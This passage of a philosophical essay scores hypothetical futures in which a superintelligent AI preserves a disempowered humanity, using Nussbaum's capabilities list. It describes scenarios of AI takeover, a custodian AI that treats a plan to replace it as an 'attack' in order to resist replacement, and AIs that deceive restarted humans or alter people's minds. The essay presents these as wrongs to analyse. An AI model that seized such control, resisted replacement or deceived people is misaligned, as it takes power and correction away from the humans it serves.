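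*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the most optimistic view of quality of life. People mistreat farm animals because they profit from them, whereas a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and so would lack that reason to mistreat them. If it set aside a small amount of matter for humanity, it could make life there very good with almost no additional resources. The essay therefore predicts that people will live comfortably but never regain power. In the discussion below it, a reader pointed out that the powerful do sometimes preserve things, as when Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor for the Smithsonian. But the reader added that you don't get to choose what they preserve, and it might be only a scan of your brain.

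### Four ways to preserve humanity

The following cases range from preserving no living people to leaving people almost entirely alone.

1. *The archive.* The AI keeps human genomes, books and recordings, along with the means to grow people again. Nobody is alive.
2. *The reserve.* Ten thousand people live in a pleasant territory, in good health and with plenty of entertainment. They can't leave, and the AI manages their breeding.
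3. *The managed world.* Eight billion people live in comfort. They travel, marry, have children and say what they like. The AI decides all large matters, such as the laws, the energy supply and what scientists may study.
4. *The guarded world.* Eight billion people govern themselves. The AI only prevents extinction and attacks on humanity, such as an engineered plague, and a human court can overrule it.

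People have discussed scenarios like the first three. Another commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggested that a stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. *Living with AGI* describes a future close to the reserve, in which people survive as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". *Permanent Disempowerment* itself predicts roughly the managed world.

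The table scores each case on life, health and the five capabilities that a custodian can most easily withhold.

| Capability | Archive | Reserve | Managed world | Guarded world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | No score: nobody is alive | Pass: people live out a full span | Pass: people live out a full span | Doubtful: the AI stops catastrophes, but poverty and cancer still kill people early |
| Bodily health | No score | Pass: the AI treats every illness | Pass: the AI treats every illness | Doubtful: it depends on people's own hospitals |
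| Bodily integrity | No score | Fail: people can't leave or decide whether to have children | Pass: people travel and have children as they choose | Pass: the AI confines nobody, though a human government might |
| Affiliation | No score | Fail: people have friends, but the AI treats them as breeding stock | Doubtful: people can form any group, but no group can change a law | Pass: people can form groups that have real power |
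| Play | No score | Doubtful: people have fun, but the AI designs the entertainment | Pass: people have free time and invent their own games | Pass: the AI leaves games alone |
| Practical reason | No score | Fail: people can't plan a family or a life elsewhere | Doubtful: people plan careers, but none that would shape their society | Pass: people can plan to change almost anything |
| Control over one's environment | No score | Fail: the AI makes every rule | Fail: people have no say in the laws that matter most | Pass: people make their own laws, and a court can overrule the AI |

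The archive gets no scores because it has no living members. It fails the survival condition, but whether the AI wronged anyone depends on how the last people died. If they all chose to have no children and died of old age, perhaps nobody has a complaint. If the AI killed eight billion people after scanning their genomes, it wronged each of them, and good records do not make up for that. Greenblatt similarly counts uploading people's minds as killing them if they did not consent and would object on reflection.

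One suggestion for restarting humanity from the archive is that AIs would pretend to be human so that the first children had a society to grow up in. These children would be a little like an orca born in a tank, with normal human faculties but no older humans to learn from. The AI would also have deceived them about who their parents and neighbours were. A judge would have to score them by the same standard as anyone else, even if the AI was pleased to have humans again.

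The guarded world has two doubtful scores on items that the reserve passes. This is realistic, because self-governing people do let each other go hungry. Suppose a fifth of the people in the guarded world lack decent health care but meet every other threshold. Giving all seven items equal weight and counting only the clear failures produces these results, where *H* is the share of people below at least one threshold and *M0* is the average share of items that people lack:

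| | *H* | *M0* |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 1 | 4/7, or about 0.57 |
| Managed world | 1 | 1/7, or about 0.14 |
| Guarded world | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1/7, or about 0.03 |

The guarded world does best by both measures, but the AI there is still open to criticism. If it could cure cancer but withholds the cure, it is letting people die through neglect, since offering the cure would take no power from them. A custodian that only prevents extinction and attack is therefore worse than one that also helps when people ask.

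Much also depends on what counts as an "attack". An AI might reasonably stop someone from releasing a plague, but it might also claim that a strike at the power station it runs on, or a plan to replace it with another AI, was an attack on humanity. If nobody could overrule such claims, the guarded world could gradually become a managed one without any change to its constitution. Whether the guarded world passes on control therefore depends on the court, and on whether the AI would obey an order it disliked.

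### What other tests would say

The simplest rival test is whether living people survive and can have descendants. The archive fails and the other three cases pass.

Tests based on well-being are more informative. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts theories of the good life into families. Hedonic theories equate the good life with happiness, and conative theories equate it with getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Nussbaum's view is closest to an objective list, but her list consists of opportunities, which people may decline.

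On a hedonic test, the reserve and the managed world could score equally well, since people in both are healthy and enjoy themselves. The guarded world would probably score worse than either, because its people would lose elections, argue about taxes and worry about their children's illnesses. A custodian whose only goal was human happiness would have a good reason to take over from them.

Someone who adds up happiness would still prefer the managed world, because it has 800,000 times as many people as the reserve. But this preference has nothing to do with how each person lives. If the reserve held eight billion people, or the managed world only 10,000, the totals could be equal.

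Whether the reserve passes under a desire theory depends on which desires count. If people in the reserve have stopped wanting to leave, all their actual desires may be satisfied. A theory could instead count what they would want if they knew more. The reserve would then probably fail, because most people who knew about the rest of the world would want to be able to see it. This version can agree with the capabilities list. Its weakness is that someone has to work out what people would want, and in the reserve that would probably be the AI.

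An older comparison of AI futures, in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), has a similar gap. Its table of twelve possible outcomes records whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether they are in control, safe and happy, and whether consciousness exists. In the "zookeeper" future, a powerful AI keeps some humans in captivity, where they are safe but unhappy and have no control. In the "benevolent dictator" future, an AI runs society well by strict rules. People are again safe and lack control, but the table lists their happiness as mixed.

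Tegmark's table therefore separates the zoo from the dictatorship only by how people feel. If the zookeeper kept its humans cheerful, as the AI in the reserve does, its row would look at least as good as the dictator's. The table has no column for whether people can leave or who decides whether they have children. It handles the guarded world better because it has a column for control. In its "gatekeeper" and "protector god" futures, an AI interferes only a little or in secret, and the table lists humans as partly in control.

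The tests compare as follows, assuming that everyone in the reserve and the managed world is happy:

| Test | Archive | Reserve | Managed world | Guarded world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare survival | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Average happiness | No score | High | High | Mixed |
| Satisfaction of actual desires | No score | High | High | Mixed |
| Tegmark's columns for humans | They don't exist | Safe and happy, without control | Safe and happy, without control | Potentially safe, happiness mixed, partly in control |
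| Capabilities | Fails the survival condition | Fails four items | Fails one item | Fails none, but two are doubtful |

If people in both the reserve and the managed world are content, only the capabilities list distinguishes the two. It also shows how much someone would gain by moving from the reserve to the managed world, even if they felt no happier. They could travel, choose whom to marry and have a child without asking permission. Both worlds would still fall short, because neither gives people political control.

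### Control as something people want

Recent accounts of a good future with AI mostly don't use Nussbaum's list, but several support or challenge it. The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that people generally try to maximise their control over their surroundings. In his view, they try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently, and find new ways of doing all this. Growiec takes these aims from theories of what an AI would do and thinks they also describe humans.

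Growiec then asks what humanity as a whole is aiming for, and borrows Yudkowsky's 2004 answer, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. Growiec believes that people would always want to keep control of their own future, so the only good outcome would be an AI that pursued what humanity truly wanted and never tried to increase its own power. Growiec can't imagine a concrete path to this, and suspects that even a bloodless and apparently benevolent takeover would lead to dystopia.

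If this is right, the managed world fails even by a test of satisfied desires, because its people would on reflection want a share of the power. That would help Nussbaum, whose case for including control rests on an ethical judgement that an AI might not share. But Growiec admits that the suspicion about benevolent takeovers is an unproven intuition. Many people also willingly hand over control to others, such as a surgeon or a pension fund, and are glad to have less to think about. And Growiec's humans want as much control as possible, including over one another, while Nussbaum's list requires only that each person have an effective share. Humanity as a whole could therefore easily have as much power as it wanted while many of its members had none.

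### Flourishing above the threshold

William MacAskill is more worried about aiming too low. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if we survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which we survive would on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of that best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

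The ratio depends heavily on these two numbers, which MacAskill presents as close to his own views. More broadly, a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. Many people would call a world like ours without its worst flaws a utopia, but on that scale it might be only slightly better than the present.

Nussbaum's list doesn't measure this kind of shortfall, because it only sets a minimum. The guarded world would pass if it got everyone above every threshold, even if it then stayed the same for a million years and could have become far better. MacAskill's scale, on the other hand, is little use for comparing the bad cases. It counts permanent disempowerment as a near-total loss of value, so the archive, the reserve and the managed world would all be close to zero. This may be reasonable for comparing whole futures over billions of years. But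 a woman in the managed world who raises her children and travels where she likes has a much better life than a woman in the reserve, and any test of preservation should reflect that difference.

MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, rather than choosing the ideal future now. Such a state would probably have little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, many options still open and careful ways of making large decisions. The guarded world could be like this if its people governed themselves thoughtfully, but the managed world could not, because its people have no way of guiding it.

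### People in the service of ants

A superintelligent AI may have options that our concepts don't fit, and by definition nobody can give an example of one that humans could not have dreamed of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore puts humans in the AI's position. In a series of short memoirs, he imagines humans who serve ants and are supposed to do what the ants would want, in the ants' own terms.

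In one memoir, humans may only do things that the ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, humans may do almost anything except change the "sacred" Ant Hill or the rest of the ants' surroundings. They fill the galaxy with scientists working to protect the ants. They also prevent new diseases and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun changes. The ants stay exactly as they were and don't know that other planets exist. In the last memoir, the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that they would like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, although its members disagree.

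Each memoir suggests a way in which the guarded world could go wrong. A custodian that acted only in ways people understood might watch them die of a disease it could have prevented. One that guarded the human way of life too strictly might stop people from changing it. One that guessed what people would want if they were wiser would be making their decisions for them. The capabilities list gives grounds for objecting to the second and third, because people who can't change their institutions, or whose guardian decides for them, lack control. The list helps less with the first, because the custodian has to choose between obeying people who don't understand the danger and acting without them.

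The analogy is weaker for humans than for ants because humans can still ask questions and judge results, as voters do when they don't understand monetary policy. Conitzer considers the possibility that we could always take a useful part in decisions, however far ahead of us an AI was, but doesn't find it very convincing. Quantum physics, for instance, is still hard to grasp intuitively after a century. But people can decide whether to fund quantum research without that intuition. The difficulty would be a choice whose consequences no human could describe even roughly, and nobody can say how common such choices would be.

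### Flourishing that users write for themselves

*Positive Alignment* is a paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. It argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build AI that helps people flourish. Because this could become paternalistic, the paper proposes that users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. A person might ask an AI to hold them to a long-term goal, such as learning a language, when they would rather be entertained. The paper distinguishes this from an AI that sets or enforces the goal on its own initiative.

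They also propose that an AI should help someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone later, and that researchers should follow users over long periods to see whether the AI supports their growth or makes them dependent. This measurement would also be useful for judging the managed world. If people there understood law, medicine and engineering less well every decade, the AI would be weakening their internal capabilities as well as keeping power from them, and they would be less able to take over if it ever offered to step aside.

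But the paper challenges any single list. Some cultures reject values such as individual agency, and Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that nobody can align an AI from a "view from nowhere". Nussbaum's list gives everyone a say in politics and protects choice in reproduction, and many people oppose one or both. She would reply that a capability leaves people free to live by their own tradition. A woman who believes that wives should obey their husbands may do so, as long as she could have refused. This answers people who want to obey, but not people who want to deny others the choice, and anyone who uses the list has to side against the second group.

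*Positive Alignment* recommends many centres of oversight, with communities adapting AI systems to their own values. People can do this as long as they have several systems to choose from and can stop using any of them. In the managed world there is one custodian, and people could customise it only if it let them.

### How many people, and how much of the universe?

A population of eight billion and one of ten thousand can get the same result on the capabilities list, because *H* and *M0* are shares of the population. In the example above, 1.6 billion people in the guarded world lack decent health care, while only 10,000 people in the reserve are below any threshold. Counting the people wronged would therefore favour the reserve, and a custodian could improve its record by keeping fewer people. Using shares avoids this, but it doesn't show whether a large population is better than a small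 one.

Some ways of changing the number of people are still wrong by the list's standards. If the AI reduced humanity from eight billion people to 10,000 by killing or sterilising the rest, it committed an enormous wrong. But if the population fell to 10,000 because people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, there would be no loss by the list's standards, while someone who thinks the world is better with more good lives in it would see a great loss.

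The list similarly fails to account for the size of humanity's future. *Permanent Disempowerment* estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If an AI gave humanity one star and kept the rest, everyone alive today would still have plenty, but in the very long run, having so little matter would limit how long people and their civilisation could last and how far anyone's abilities could grow. In a footnote to *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a terrarium when it could have filled the stars would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy.

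A judge using the list could object that the AI divided up the galaxies without asking anyone, which would be a failure of political control. If people had agreed to the division after a fair debate, the judge would find no failure, although later generations would lose just as much. Nobody needs a galaxy to live a life worthy of human dignity, and a list that required one would imply that everyone in history had fallen below the threshold. The reasons for wanting humanity to have more are reasons to value a long and varied future, and Nussbaum's theory of justice was never meant to supply them.

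### May people change what they are?

The species norm assumes that people will remain human. In *Transcending Humanity*, an essay in her 1990 book *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum considers whether they should want to remain human. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus a life without ageing or death if he will stay with her. He chooses to go home to Penelope, though they will both grow old. Nussbaum argues that readers side with him because many things we value make sense only for beings with our limits. A god who can't die has little opportunity to be brave, and a race between runners who could be anywhere instantly would be pointless.

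She thinks people should fight disease and early death rather than accept whatever happens to them, and should try to become more perceptive and generous than most of us are. But she rejects the wish to leave human life behind for the life of some other kind of being, as though that would be a better life *for us*.

Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, disagree. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Nick Bostrom calls someone posthuman if their health span, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach. He argues that such a life could be extremely good, and that someone could become posthuman gradually and still be the same person. Similarly, children grow into adults with interests they couldn't have understood at five, and we don't usually think they have lost out by not staying children.

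Bostrom's argument is more convincing, at least for changes that people choose. Nussbaum shows that some human goods would disappear, but new ones might replace them. An immortal could also still risk losing a friend or wasting a century on a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares side with Bostrom here, despite their fear of AI. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, also from the supplement to their book, they hope that humanity will one day transform itself, and they call a civilisation locked into present values forever "outright dystopian".

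A custodian that banned all enhancement to keep humans authentic would be treating them like Conitzer's Ant Hill and taking one of the largest decisions in their lives away from them. It could also go wrong by altering them without asking, which could make them easier to satisfy. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains without their informed consent so that they approve of it, but does not count informed decisions to change, however strange the result. Consent seems the right test for the people who make the decision.

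Nussbaum's list doesn't settle what a judge should expect for the descendants of the preserved humans. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) treats the list as one that people can add to but can't remove items from without violating human dignity. On that reading, parents could give their children a new sense or a longer life, but could not have children born without any ability to grieve, which Nussbaum includes under emotions, even if the children would be happier that way.

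The hardest case for the list would arise in the managed world. Suppose the AI there offers a safe, painless treatment that removes all interest in politics and passes to one's children. It explains the effects honestly, and over a century everyone accepts. Their great-grandchildren have no say in the laws and would find a vote useless. If a judge scores them by the new norm, the AI has turned a failing world into a passing one by changing the people in it. If the judge keeps the old norm, the AI fails for withholding something that none of them would gain from having. A judge could settle the case of the meat chickens by asking whether a living bird would gain from walking well, but the same test favours the AI here. The judge could still fault the AI for offering people a treatment that removed their desire for power when it could have given them some power.
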